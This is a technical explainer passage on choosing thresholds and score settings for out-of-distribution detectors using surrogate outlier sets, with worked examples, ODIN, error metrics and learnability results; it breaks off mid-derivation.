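# Surrogate validation sets for out-of-distribution detectors: tuning on noise, adversarial examples and unrelated data

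## What an out-of-distribution detector is and what has to be tuned

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. Developers attach one to a classifier because a classifier returns a class from a fixed list even when an image shows something that is not on the list, and often does so with high confidence. The detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a cut-off. Developers have to choose the cut-off, and usually a few settings that affect the score, before the novel inputs arrive. They often tune these on a surrogate set, a collection of stand-in outliers such as unrelated photographs or random noise.

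Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained a classifier on ten categories of Baltic zooplankton, and it labelled about 97% of new images from those categories correctly. They then ran it on categories they had left out. It labelled most bivalves as gastropods, so a water sample full of bivalves would look like a bloom of gastropods, and it often labelled fibres as copepods. Its mean confidence on the left-out images was 0.71, and for 28% of them it was above 0.90. On bubbles and fibres, which are not plankton, the mean was 0.86.

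An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the same source as the model's training data. It is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from another source, such as an unknown class or a different kind of image. Both terms are relative to a model, so a bivalve is OOD for a classifier without a bivalve class but ID for one that has it. Familiar things in unfamiliar form are borderline cases. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the current version of a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID for a dog classifier because the label still applies.

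### The simplest score

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the largest of these probabilities to detect unfamiliar inputs. With the sign arranged so that higher means more anomalous, the *score* is

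$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

and the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $s(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the *threshold*. Suppose a three-class network gives a familiar image the logits 5, 1 and 0. The largest probability is 0.98 and the score is 0.02. A novel image with logits 2.5, 1 and 0.5 has a largest probability of 0.74 and a score of 0.26. Any threshold between 0.02 and 0.26 separates the two.

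In practice, the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs overlap. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean top softmax probability of 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Yet in about nine out of ten random pairings of a real digit with a noise image, the digit got the higher value. The softmax score therefore ranks inputs fairly well but is unreliable as a probability, so a threshold set from first principles, say at 50%, can't be expected to work.

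### What there is to tune

The word "tuning" covers decisions that behave quite differently.

*Score parameters* change how the score is computed. One example is the temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. The detector ODIN, introduced in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), is based in part on it. Temperature can change which of two images gets the higher anomaly score. For example, if image A has logits 4, 2 and 2 and image B has logits 4, 3 and −5, the scores at $T = 1$ are 0.21 for A and 0.27 for B, so B is more anomalous. At $T = 10$ they are 0.62 for A and 0.57 for B, so A is more anomalous. Choosing the temperature on a surrogate set can therefore affect which inputs the detector ranks as most anomalous.

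Other detectors differ in which score parameters they have and how many. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares several. ReAct has one parameter, the level at which it clips large activations inside the network. KNN, which scores an input by its distance to nearby training examples, also has one, the number of neighbours. VRA, which damps low activations, amplifies intermediate ones and clips high ones, has three. PLF, a more general method of the same family, has seven.

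A detector that combines several scores also needs *weights*. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from the nearest class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the distance-based methods. The detector's ensemble version takes this measurement at several layers of the network and computes a weighted sum of the results, $s(x) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, s_\ell(x)$. The weights $w_\ell$ are score parameters too, but they deserve separate mention because developers typically fit them all at once, by training a small classifier to tell ID data from the surrogate outliers. Such a classifier can rely on features that distinguish only that particular surrogate.

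Changing the *threshold* does not change how the detector ranks inputs. A lower threshold catches more novel inputs but also flags more familiar ones. The threshold is the only setting a developer can choose from ID data alone, for instance by fixing the share of ID inputs to accept.

### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a detector tested on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 novel images might accept 950 of the ID images and 300 of the novel ones.

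| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | share of ID inputs that the detector flags | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| Miss rate | share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| FPR95 | miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs | 30% |
| Detection error | half the false alarm rate plus half the miss rate | 17.5% |
| AUROC | probability that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input | between 66.5% and 98.5% |

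Detection error, as Liang and colleagues define it, assumes that half of all inputs are novel, which is true of few deployments. If one input in a hundred is novel, then 10,000 inputs produce 495 false alarms and 70 correct detections at this threshold.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) involves no threshold, which is why the example gives only a wide range for it. There are a million ways to pair one ID image with one novel image. The 700 flagged novel images all score above the 950 accepted ID images, which puts 665,000 pairs in the right order. The 300 missed novel images all score below the 50 flagged ID images, which puts 15,000 pairs in the wrong order. The counts don't determine the order of the other 320,000 pairs. A random score has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking has 100%.

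FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and its meaning depends on which class is called positive. Liang and colleagues call ID positive, so a false positive is a novel image that the detector accepts, and FPR95 is a miss rate. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, call OOD positive, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers. In the example, that rate is neither the 5% nor the 30%, and the counts given aren't enough to calculate it. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both usages in the literature, along with papers that never define the positive class.

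Papers published since that complaint still define FPR95 inconsistently. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on detection in graph-structured data, describes it as the rate at which ID samples are classified as OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of the same field, defines it as the miss rate, the rate at which OOD samples are classified as ID, and notes that other studies do the reverse. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, calls OOD the positive class but sets the threshold to accept 95% of *ID* data, which also yields the miss rate. AUROC is the same under either convention.

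### The recurring datasets

Most of the evidence on tuning comes from a handful of public image collections.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as bird and truck |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format with 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10 but some close, such as pickup truck |
| SVHN | 32×32 colour photographs of house numbers, with the digits 0 to 9 as classes |
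| ImageNet | a large photograph collection, usually in a version with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images |
| TinyImageNet | 200 of the ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels |
| LSUN | photographs of scenes, with ten scene types in the test set |

In a typical experiment, one of these datasets supplies the ID data and the others serve as the outliers. Image preparation can affect how hard the outliers are to detect. Liang and colleagues cropped or shrank TinyImageNet and LSUN images to 32×32 pixels to match CIFAR. Zhang and colleagues later left the shrunken versions out of their benchmark because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect.

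Outliers that closely resemble the training data are *near-OOD*, and those that clearly do not are *far-OOD*. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD images differ from the ID data only in what they depict, while far-OOD images also come from an obviously different visual domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are near-OOD, while images of house numbers, textures and scenes are far-OOD.

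That criterion gives no clear answer for ImageNet's thousand varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Far" therefore mostly means "easy to detect" on ImageNet, so the softmax score has a higher average AUROC on far-OOD sets (85%) than on near-OOD sets (76%). On CIFAR-100, where the grouping is by content, the same score averages 80% on near-OOD and 78% on far-OOD, which shows that outliers that look less like the training data are not always easier to detect.

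### Why thresholds mostly go untested

Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC because it "sidesteps the issue of threshold selection", and the field followed. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper on OOD detection that omitted it. FPR95 does involve a threshold, but evaluators normally set it afterwards from the test scores. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold also changes with the outlier set. A deployed detector has one threshold, fixed in advance, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, also points out.

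Detectors are often tuned for AUROC too. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues choose the score parameters that give the highest AUROC on a validation set of outliers, and Mondal and colleagues also optimise AUROC. Most published results on surrogate sets therefore concern the score and don't show whether a threshold chosen on the surrogate would still work on other data.

A detector with a good AUROC can still reject many known inputs, depending on its threshold. In the plankton study, the softmax score had an AUROC of 92%. Chen and colleagues kept the classifier and score fixed and used several rules to choose thresholds on validation images. The rule that maximised F1, a common summary of detection quality, gave a threshold that accepted only 43% of the known plankton in the test images. A rule aimed at correct abundance estimates gave one that accepted 92%.

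Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran a similar check with ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier. A threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images missed 51% of SVHN images. A threshold set using CIFAR-100 as the surrogate missed only 17%, but had a false alarm rate of 20%. The AUROC is 90% in both cases. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) did this kind of check systematically in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They fit the detector, including its threshold, on one outlier set and measured its accuracy on a different one. They found that the usual practice of fitting and testing on the same outlier set gives optimistic results.

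### Tuning on outliers and training on them

Many detectors in this literature are *post-hoc*, meaning they work on an already trained network without retraining it. Tuning such a detector on a surrogate set changes only a few numbers in the detector.

*Outlier exposure*, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, changes the network. For a classifier $f$ it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\big[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\big]$$

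The left-hand term is the ordinary classification loss. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the network's output on an outlier, and it is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. Training therefore lowers the network's confidence on outliers, which makes them easier to detect with the plain softmax score. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, training with outliers from a huge web collection reduced the false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% at the threshold that catches 95% of test outliers.

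Outliers have far more influence when they are used for training than for tuning, because training can change every weight in the network. Training also requires a large, varied set of outliers and access to the training process. Hendrycks and colleagues did both, training on outliers and tuning $\lambda$ on separate validation outliers.

### The stand-ins

Mondal and colleagues found that the choice of tuning set can change which of several leading detectors comes out best. These are the usual candidates:

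- Unrelated image datasets are the default, for instance TinyImageNet photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.
- Some benchmarks hold out part of the test outliers for tuning, which *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), a study of recognising radio transmitters by their signals, criticises as potentially unrealistic in practice.
- Noise images have random pixel values and cost nothing to make.
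- Adversarial examples are ID images with a small perturbation that raises the classifier's loss, commonly from the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM).
- Held-out classes are categories that the developer removes from the training data, so that a network trained on the remaining ones has never seen them.
- Synthetic outliers are artificial anomalies that developers build for a particular field, such as fake defects on pictures of sound industrial parts.

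## How a mismatched surrogate moves the threshold and misdirects the score

The inputs a detector receives after deployment differ from all of these stand-ins. An invented example shows how this difference can affect the detector, using numbers simple enough to compute every error rate exactly.

### A surrogate at the wrong distance

Suppose the scores of ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of the real novel inputs follow N(2,1). The developer has no novel inputs yet and tunes on a surrogate set whose scores follow N(*m*,1), choosing the threshold $\tau$ that minimises the average of the false alarm rate and the surrogate's miss rate:

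$$\tfrac12\big[1-\Phi(\tau)\big]+\tfrac12\,\Phi(\tau-m)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Raising $\tau$ slightly removes false alarms in proportion to the height of the ID curve at $\tau$ and adds misses in proportion to the height of the surrogate's curve there. The best threshold for separating ID data from the surrogate is therefore where the two curves cross, halfway between their means, so $\tau = m/2$ regardless of the real novel inputs.

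| Threshold set on | Threshold | False alarms | Misses on the surrogate | Misses on real novel inputs | Average of false alarms and real misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far surrogate, N(6,1) | 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 84% | 42% |
| Close surrogate, N(1,1) | 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 6.7% | 19% |
| Real novel inputs, N(2,1) | 1 | 15.9% | n/a | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| ID data alone, 95% accepted | 1.645 | 5% | n/a | 36% | 21% |

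The far surrogate gives the best validation results but the worst detector. Both error rates are 0.13% in validation, but the deployed detector misses 84% of the novel inputs. With the close surrogate, the validation results look poor, but the detector comes within three points of the best achievable average. AUROC on the real novel inputs is 92% in all four rows because the threshold doesn't affect the ranking.

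False alarms from too low a threshold are also easier for a developer to notice than misses from too high a threshold. False alarms show up on ID validation data before deployment, while measuring misses takes novel inputs. There is a limit to how close a surrogate can usefully be to the ID data, since the two coincide at $m = 0$, but no limit to how far away it can be.

The ODIN threshold that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set on CIFAR-100 erred in the same way as the one set on the close surrogate.

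The last row of the table uses no outliers at all. It fixes the false alarm rate, and the miss rate is then whatever the novel inputs make it. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, give the formula for normally distributed scores. If ID scores follow N(0,1) and novel scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate is

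$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

This gives the 36% in the table. If the novel scores had the same mean but twice the spread, it would be 43%.

All of this assumes that the developer weights false alarms and misses equally. Suppose instead that one input in a hundred is novel and the developer minimises the total number of mistakes. The best threshold is then $m/2 + \ln(99)/m$, which is 3.3 for the real novel inputs, 3.8 for the far surrogate and 5.1 for the close one. The close surrogate now gives the highest threshold, at which the detector misses 99.9% of the real novel inputs. This happens because the close outliers overlap heavily with the ID data, and when ID inputs outnumber them 99 to 1, flagging almost nothing produces the fewest mistakes. A close surrogate therefore lowers the threshold only if the developer gives misses enough weight.

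### A surrogate in the wrong direction

So far the score has been fixed, but tuning can also change it. A mismatched surrogate can then make the score worse in ways that changing the threshold cannot fix.

Suppose a detector scores each image with a weighted sum, $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ measures how unusual the image's colours are and $x_2$ measures how unusual its shapes are. The features are independent and have unit variance. ID images centre on (0,0). The surrogate images have strange colours and ordinary shapes, so they centre on (6,0). The novel images have ordinary colours and strange shapes, and centre on (0,3).

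By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for telling the surrogate from the ID data is the ratio of their probability densities. Its logarithm here is $6x_1 - 18$, which doesn't depend on $x_2$. A linear classifier trained on enough of this data would also put all its weight on colour.

| Score | AUROC on the surrogate | AUROC on the novel images |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone | 99.999% | 50% |
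| $x_1 + x_2$ | 99.87% | 93% |
| $x_2$ alone | 50% | 98% |

Dropping the shape feature gains about 0.1 percentage points on the surrogate and loses 43 points on the novel images. With $x_1$ alone, novel and ID images have identical score distributions, so the detector flags the same share of both at any threshold. At a 5% false alarm rate, it misses 95% of the novel images.

A mismatched surrogate can make the detector worse than chance. If the surrogate images had plainer shapes than the ID images, for example with a centre at (6,−3), the best weights would be proportional to 6 and −3. The detector would then treat strange shapes as a sign that an image is ID, and its AUROC on the novel images would be 17%.

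The risk from a mismatched surrogate depends on how much of the detector it determines. A surrogate used only to set the threshold cannot misdirect the score, but one used to fit the weights of a Mahalanobis ensemble can misdirect it a lot. The most exposed detector is an ordinary classifier trained to separate ID data from one set of outliers. Shafaei and colleagues point out that when an outlier turns up that this set does not represent, the developer is back at the original problem.

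Some detectors deliberately use the density ratio, dividing an input's probability under a model of the ID data by its probability under a second model. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, group these methods under the "OOD proxy framework" and defend the ratio as principled. That holds if the proxy is right, but in the colour-and-shape example the ratio that is optimal for detecting the surrogate is useless for detecting the novel images.

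Ye and colleagues found the same kind of damage when labelled anomalies were used to train detectors, not just to tune them. Using images of clothing, satellite data and records of radio-spectrum misuse, they compared anomaly detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on some labelled anomalies. The labelled anomalies improved detection of some kinds of test anomaly and worsened it for others.

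### Saturation

Tuning compares candidate settings, so it needs a surrogate on which they perform differently. If we move the surrogate in the colour-and-shape example out to (20,0) and draw 1,000 images from it and 1,000 from the ID data, the score $x_1$ alone will almost certainly rank all million pairs correctly. So will $x_1 + x_2$ and a score that gives shape 1.7 times the weight of colour. These candidates all have an AUROC of 100% on the surrogate, but on the novel images they range from 50% to 97%. The surrogate is *saturated*, so the choice among the candidates is arbitrary, and the software might return whichever it tried first.

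Thresholds saturate too. If the surrogate's scores follow N(20,1) in the one-dimensional example, the highest of 1,000 ID scores will be a little above 3 and the lowest surrogate score will be near 17. Any threshold in the gap makes no errors on the tuning data, but one at the bottom misses nearly nine in ten of the real novel inputs, and one in the middle misses practically all of them.

A surrogate that no candidate can distinguish from ID data has much the same effect. All candidates then have an AUROC near 50%, and sampling noise determines which one is selected.

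Developers can at least detect saturation by looking at the surrogate results of all the candidates, not just the best one. A harder surrogate fixes saturation but not a mismatch of direction. With the surrogate at (1,0), $x_1$ alone has an AUROC of 76% on it and $x_1 + x_2$ has 69%, a clear difference in favour of the score that is useless on the novel images.

### When a result on the surrogate carries over

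A miss rate measured on the surrogate is informative about real outliers if their scores are similar to the surrogate's or higher.

**Similar scores.** The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The score is at most $\tau$" is an event, and its probability is the miss rate. So for every threshold,

$$\big|\,\text{miss}_{\text{real}}(\tau)-\text{miss}_{\text{surrogate}}(\tau)\,\big|\;\le\; \text{TV}$$

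where TV is the distance between the two score distributions. For the close surrogate, N(1,1), the distance to N(2,1) is 0.38 and the miss rate changes by 24 points, from 31% to 6.7%. For the far surrogate the distance is 0.95 and the change is 84 points.

The bound also applies to choosing settings. Suppose the distance is at most $\delta$ for every candidate score. Then the average of the false alarm and miss rates on real outliers differs from the average on the surrogate by at most $\delta/2$, because the false alarm rate is the same in both. The candidate chosen on the surrogate can look better than it is by up to $\delta/2$, and the best candidate can look worse by up to $\delta/2$. On real outliers, the chosen candidate's average is therefore within $\delta$ of the best candidate's.

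A surrogate needs to resemble the real outliers only in the scores it receives. Random noise looks nothing like photographs of unknown animals, but it would be a perfect surrogate for them if a detector gave both the same distribution of scores. However, the scores have to be similar for every candidate under comparison, including candidates that weight the features very differently. Measuring the distance between the two score distributions also requires real outliers, so the condition is more useful for explaining why a surrogate worked than for predicting whether one will.

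**Higher scores.** Real outliers score *stochastically higher* than the surrogate if, for every value $t$, at least as large a share of them scores above $t$. It follows at once that

$$\text{miss}_{\text{real}}(\tau)\;\le\;\text{miss}_{\text{surrogate}}(\tau)$$

at every threshold, so the surrogate's miss rate is an upper bound. The close surrogate satisfies this condition, and its 31% is a safe overestimate of the real 6.7%. For the far surrogate the order is reversed, and its 0.13% is a lower bound, which is no use to anyone worried about misses.

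The threshold can miss more of the real novel inputs than of the surrogate even if the real inputs score higher on average. If the real scores had mean 2 but a standard deviation of 4, the threshold of 0.5 would miss 35% of them, compared with 31% of the scores from a surrogate with mean 1. This could easily happen when the novel inputs are a mixture and some look much like ID data.

The condition is the best argument for tuning on difficult outliers. Mondal and colleagues tune on classes held out of the training data, and hypothesise that a detector able to separate these nearby examples from ID data will also catch more distant outliers. That is plausible for a fixed score that rises steadily with distance from the training data, but not all scores do. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, the softmax score had a slightly lower average AUROC on far-OOD sets than on near-OOD sets, which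 could not happen if every far set scored stochastically higher than every near one.

Tuning the score can also make distant outliers harder to detect than a nearer surrogate. For example, the surrogate at (1,0) leads the developer to use $x_1$ alone with a threshold of 0.5. The novel images at (0,3) lie three times as far from the ID centre as the surrogate, but the detector misses 69% of them and only 31% of the surrogate samples. So "nearer than the real outliers" has to mean nearer to the ID data in the tuned score.

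### What is possible without assumptions about the outliers

Both conditions are assumptions about inputs nobody has seen. A method that needed no such assumptions would be better, and theorists have studied whether one can exist.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, put the question in terms of learning theory, and gave a longer treatment in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They consider a family $\mathcal{D}$ of possible situations, each pairing an ID distribution with an outlier distribution. An algorithm $A$ sees $n$ ID examples, $S$, and picks a detector from a class $\mathcal{H}$. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm satisfies

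$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n)\quad\text{for every } D\in\mathcal{D}$$

where $R_D$ is the expected loss in situation $D$ and $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough ID data the algorithm has to come close to the best detector in the class, whichever situation it is in.

If the family contains all situations, detection is not learnable for any class of detectors that offers a real choice. In the one-dimensional example, novel scores could follow N(1,1) in one situation and N(2,1) in another, with the same ID data in both. An algorithm given only ID data, however much, can't distinguish the two situations, so it has to return the same threshold for both, even though the best thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

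Knowing the outlier distribution exactly is not always enough either. Fang and colleagues also require a single detector to do well whatever share of the inputs is novel. For a single pair of distributions, this is possible only if one detector in the class can match both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate in the class. That is usually impossible when the distributions overlap. For example, with novel scores at N(2,1), the best threshold is 1 if half the inputs are novel and 3.3 if one in a hundred is.

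Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, out-of-distribution detection remains unlearnable for classes of finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a set of decision rules is), even when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, as with photographs of trucks and house numbers. These classes generally include standard neural networks. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so the difficulty isn't confined to thresholds.

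Their positive results hold only in restricted situations. With finitely many possible ID distributions and bounded inputs, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single detector can be near-optimal on the ID data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. They expect this to hold for images when the outliers clearly differ from the ID data in both content and style (far-OOD). They advise giving up on a universal detector and designing different ones for different settings.

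Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found this view too pessimistic. They take the share of novel inputs as known, allow any detector, and also consider a weaker kind of learnability in which the amount of data needed may depend on the distribution. Even so, a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. Detection does become learnable if every outlier lies more than a fixed distance $g$ from the whole region of possible ID inputs. If that region also has a known maximum size, one sample size is enough for all distributions. Assuming smooth densities can replace the gap requirement.

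Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if it is not an outlier in any situation consistent with the training data. Under the gap assumption, it accepts every input within $g$ of a training example. This makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with the assumed gap $g$ as its threshold, so it needs no surrogate set. But $g$ is an assumption about the outliers, so it can't be determined from ID data. Choosing $g$ from a surrogate set that is too far away would make the threshold too loose, as in the far-surrogate case.

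*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every score has outlier distributions on which it does no better than chance. A score reduces each image to one number, and many different images get the same number. An outlier distribution can therefore favor different images from the in-distribution data yet produce the same distribution of scores.

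Their illustration uses two-dimensional ID data from a standard normal distribution and treats low probability density as the sign of an anomaly. The density depends only on the distance from the origin. Moving each ID point onto the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, without changing its distance from the origin, produces data that looks nothing like the original round cloud. But its scores have exactly the same distribution, so the AUROC is 50% even though the detector uses the true ID density. The images with strange shapes were the same kind of blind spot for the colour score, and tuning on a surrogate can move such blind spots but can't remove them all.

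These theorems concern the worst case, and real outliers are not chosen to defeat the detector. But they show that a developer must assume something about the outliers, whether through a surrogate set, a gap or the choice of a score. Without such an assumption, the developer can still use ID data to control the false alarm rate, but cannot control the miss rate.

### Uniform artificial outliers

If developers must make an assumption about outliers, the most neutral one might seem to be that outliers are equally likely to occur anywhere. Developers can implement this by scattering artificial outliers uniformly over the space around the ID data.

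Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out what such outliers do. Let $\mu$ be any reference distribution, uniform or not, and let $h(x)$ be the density of the ID data relative to $\mu$, so that $h(x) = 3$ means ID inputs are three times as concentrated around $x$ as reference samples are. Call $x$ anomalous if $h(x) \le \rho$ for some chosen level $\rho$. Now mix ID examples and samples from $\mu$ in proportions $\frac{1}{1+\rho}$ and $\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}$. The probability that a point $x$ of the mixture is an ID example is

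$$P(\text{ID}\mid x)=\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

which exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > \rho$. The best classifier for separating ID data from artificial outliers is therefore also the best detector of regions where ID data are sparse relative to $\mu$. This makes a common trick rigorous, and lets developers compare detectors and choose their settings without a single real outlier. Steinwart and colleagues did this for a computer's network traffic, with 12 features per hour over 16 months and uniform samples as the outliers.

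Steinwart and colleagues point out that $\mu$ and $\rho$ together *define* an anomaly. If a user wants to find inputs that are rare relative to $\mu$, then $\mu$ cannot be wrong. But if the user wants to find intrusions, $\mu$ is a guess about what intrusions look like, and a detector can be close to perfect on the artificial problem and very poor on the real one. A uniform $\mu$ is also a guess, and what counts as uniform depends on how the developer measures the inputs, since values spread evenly over a scale are no longer evenly spread once they are squared.

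Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, had already used uniform outliers purely for tuning. Their detector draws a closed boundary around the ID data, with one setting for how closely the boundary follows the data and another for how many training examples may fall outside it. They chose both settings by minimising the average of an estimated false alarm rate and the share of artificial outliers inside the boundary, a measure of its volume.

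They tested the method on small patches of image texture, with patches of a different texture as the real outliers. With 160 features per patch and 100,000 artificial outliers, the surrogate was saturated, and automatic tuning and twelve manual settings all accepted at most 0.02% of the artificial outliers. They accepted from 0.6% to 42% of the real outliers, and automatic tuning accepted the most. Because the artificial outliers contributed nothing, the tuning depended only on the false alarm term, which is lowest for the loosest boundary. One manual setting accepted only 3.5% of the real outliers, but it rejected 17% of the ID patches, compared with 5% for the automatic choice.

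Geometry explains the saturation. Suppose the ID data fill a cube and the artificial outliers fill a cube with edges 10% longer. In 10 dimensions, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume. In 160 dimensions, it has about 4 million times the volume, so 100,000 artificial outliers would probably all miss the ID region. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the ratio about $10^{127}$. Images with uniformly random pixels apply the same construction to photographs. Mondal and colleagues found that a related kind of image, Gaussian noise, was effective for tuning only in limited settings.

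Tax and Duin got better results with fewer features. With 12 features, the automatically tuned detector accepted 5% of the artificial outliers, enough for a usable estimate of volume, and 16% of the real ones. When they drew the artificial outliers from a box instead of a sphere, the detector accepted 51% of the real outliers, because in 12 dimensions a sphere fills only about 0.03% of the box around it and nearly all the samples fell in the corners of the box.

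On another pair of textures, tuning failed even though the surrogate was not saturated. The detector accepted 10% of the artificial outliers and 99% of the real ones. The ID texture consisted of long straws, and the outlier texture consisted of shorter pieces of the same straws. In the feature space, the outliers formed a tight cluster inside the ID data, so a boundary that encloses the ID data in as little volume as possible also encloses them, however many artificial outliers the developer generates.

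Detectors that flag low probability density, in effect using a uniform reference, fail in a similar way on photographs. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this to errors in the models, since house numbers presumably don't occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, and they show that these errors can be very small. Suppose there are a million possible ID images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible outliers. A model that wrongly assigns just over 1% of its probability to the outliers makes each of them more likely than any ID image. It would still generate ID images almost 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on ID data would fall only from −13.82 to −13.83.

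## Unrelated image datasets as the surrogate

Artificial outliers drawn from a uniform distribution almost never resemble photographs, so developers of image detectors usually tune on other photographs, which are realistic and freely available in public datasets. For several years, though, researchers tuned and tested detectors on the same dataset, so their results didn't show how well the settings would work on other data. ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, illustrates both how this tuning works and the problem with testing on the tuning dataset.

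### How ODIN works

ODIN modifies a trained classifier's softmax score in two ways. It first divides the logits by the temperature $T$, which gives softmax probabilities $p_k(x;T)$. When $T$ is large, the top probability depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. In the earlier example, the average gap was 2 for image A and 5 for image B, which is why B looked more familiar at $T = 10$. Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have larger average gaps than outliers, which helps detection. At $T = 1$ the score also depends on how unequal the gaps are. This hurts detection because, among images with the same average gap, ID images tend to have more unequal gaps, which lowers their top probability. A high temperature removes the effect of unequal gaps, and raising it beyond about $T = 100$ changes little.

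ODIN then alters the image itself. It shifts every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the top probability:

$$\tilde x = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big)$$

To first order, the shift raises the logarithm of the top probability by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for ID images, so the shift raises their top probability more. Suppose an ID image and an OOD image both have a top probability of 0.90 at $T = 1$, with gradient sums of 50 and 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, the probabilities rise to about 0.97 and 0.93. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

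Finally, ODIN runs the altered image through the network, computes $s(x) = 1-\max_k p_k(\tilde x;T)$ and flags the image if the score exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Liang and colleagues set $\tau$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. The outliers therefore determine only $T$ and $\varepsilon$.

### Tuning on the test outliers

For each outlier dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images for tuning. They tried every combination of ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on those images. They then tested the detector on the rest of the same dataset.

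Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) report in *Generalized ODIN* that ODIN used a separate $\varepsilon$ for each outlier dataset, found by a new search each time. The Mahalanobis detector likewise used separate layer weights for each outlier dataset. In response, Hsu and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ from ID data alone.

A results table produced this way describes several detectors, each adjusted to the outliers in its own row. A deployed detector has one group of settings and can't switch to another when house numbers arrive instead of bedrooms. Let $m_j(\theta)$ be the miss rate on outlier set $j$ with settings $\theta$, and let $\theta_i$ be the settings tuned on set $i$. For $J$ outlier sets,

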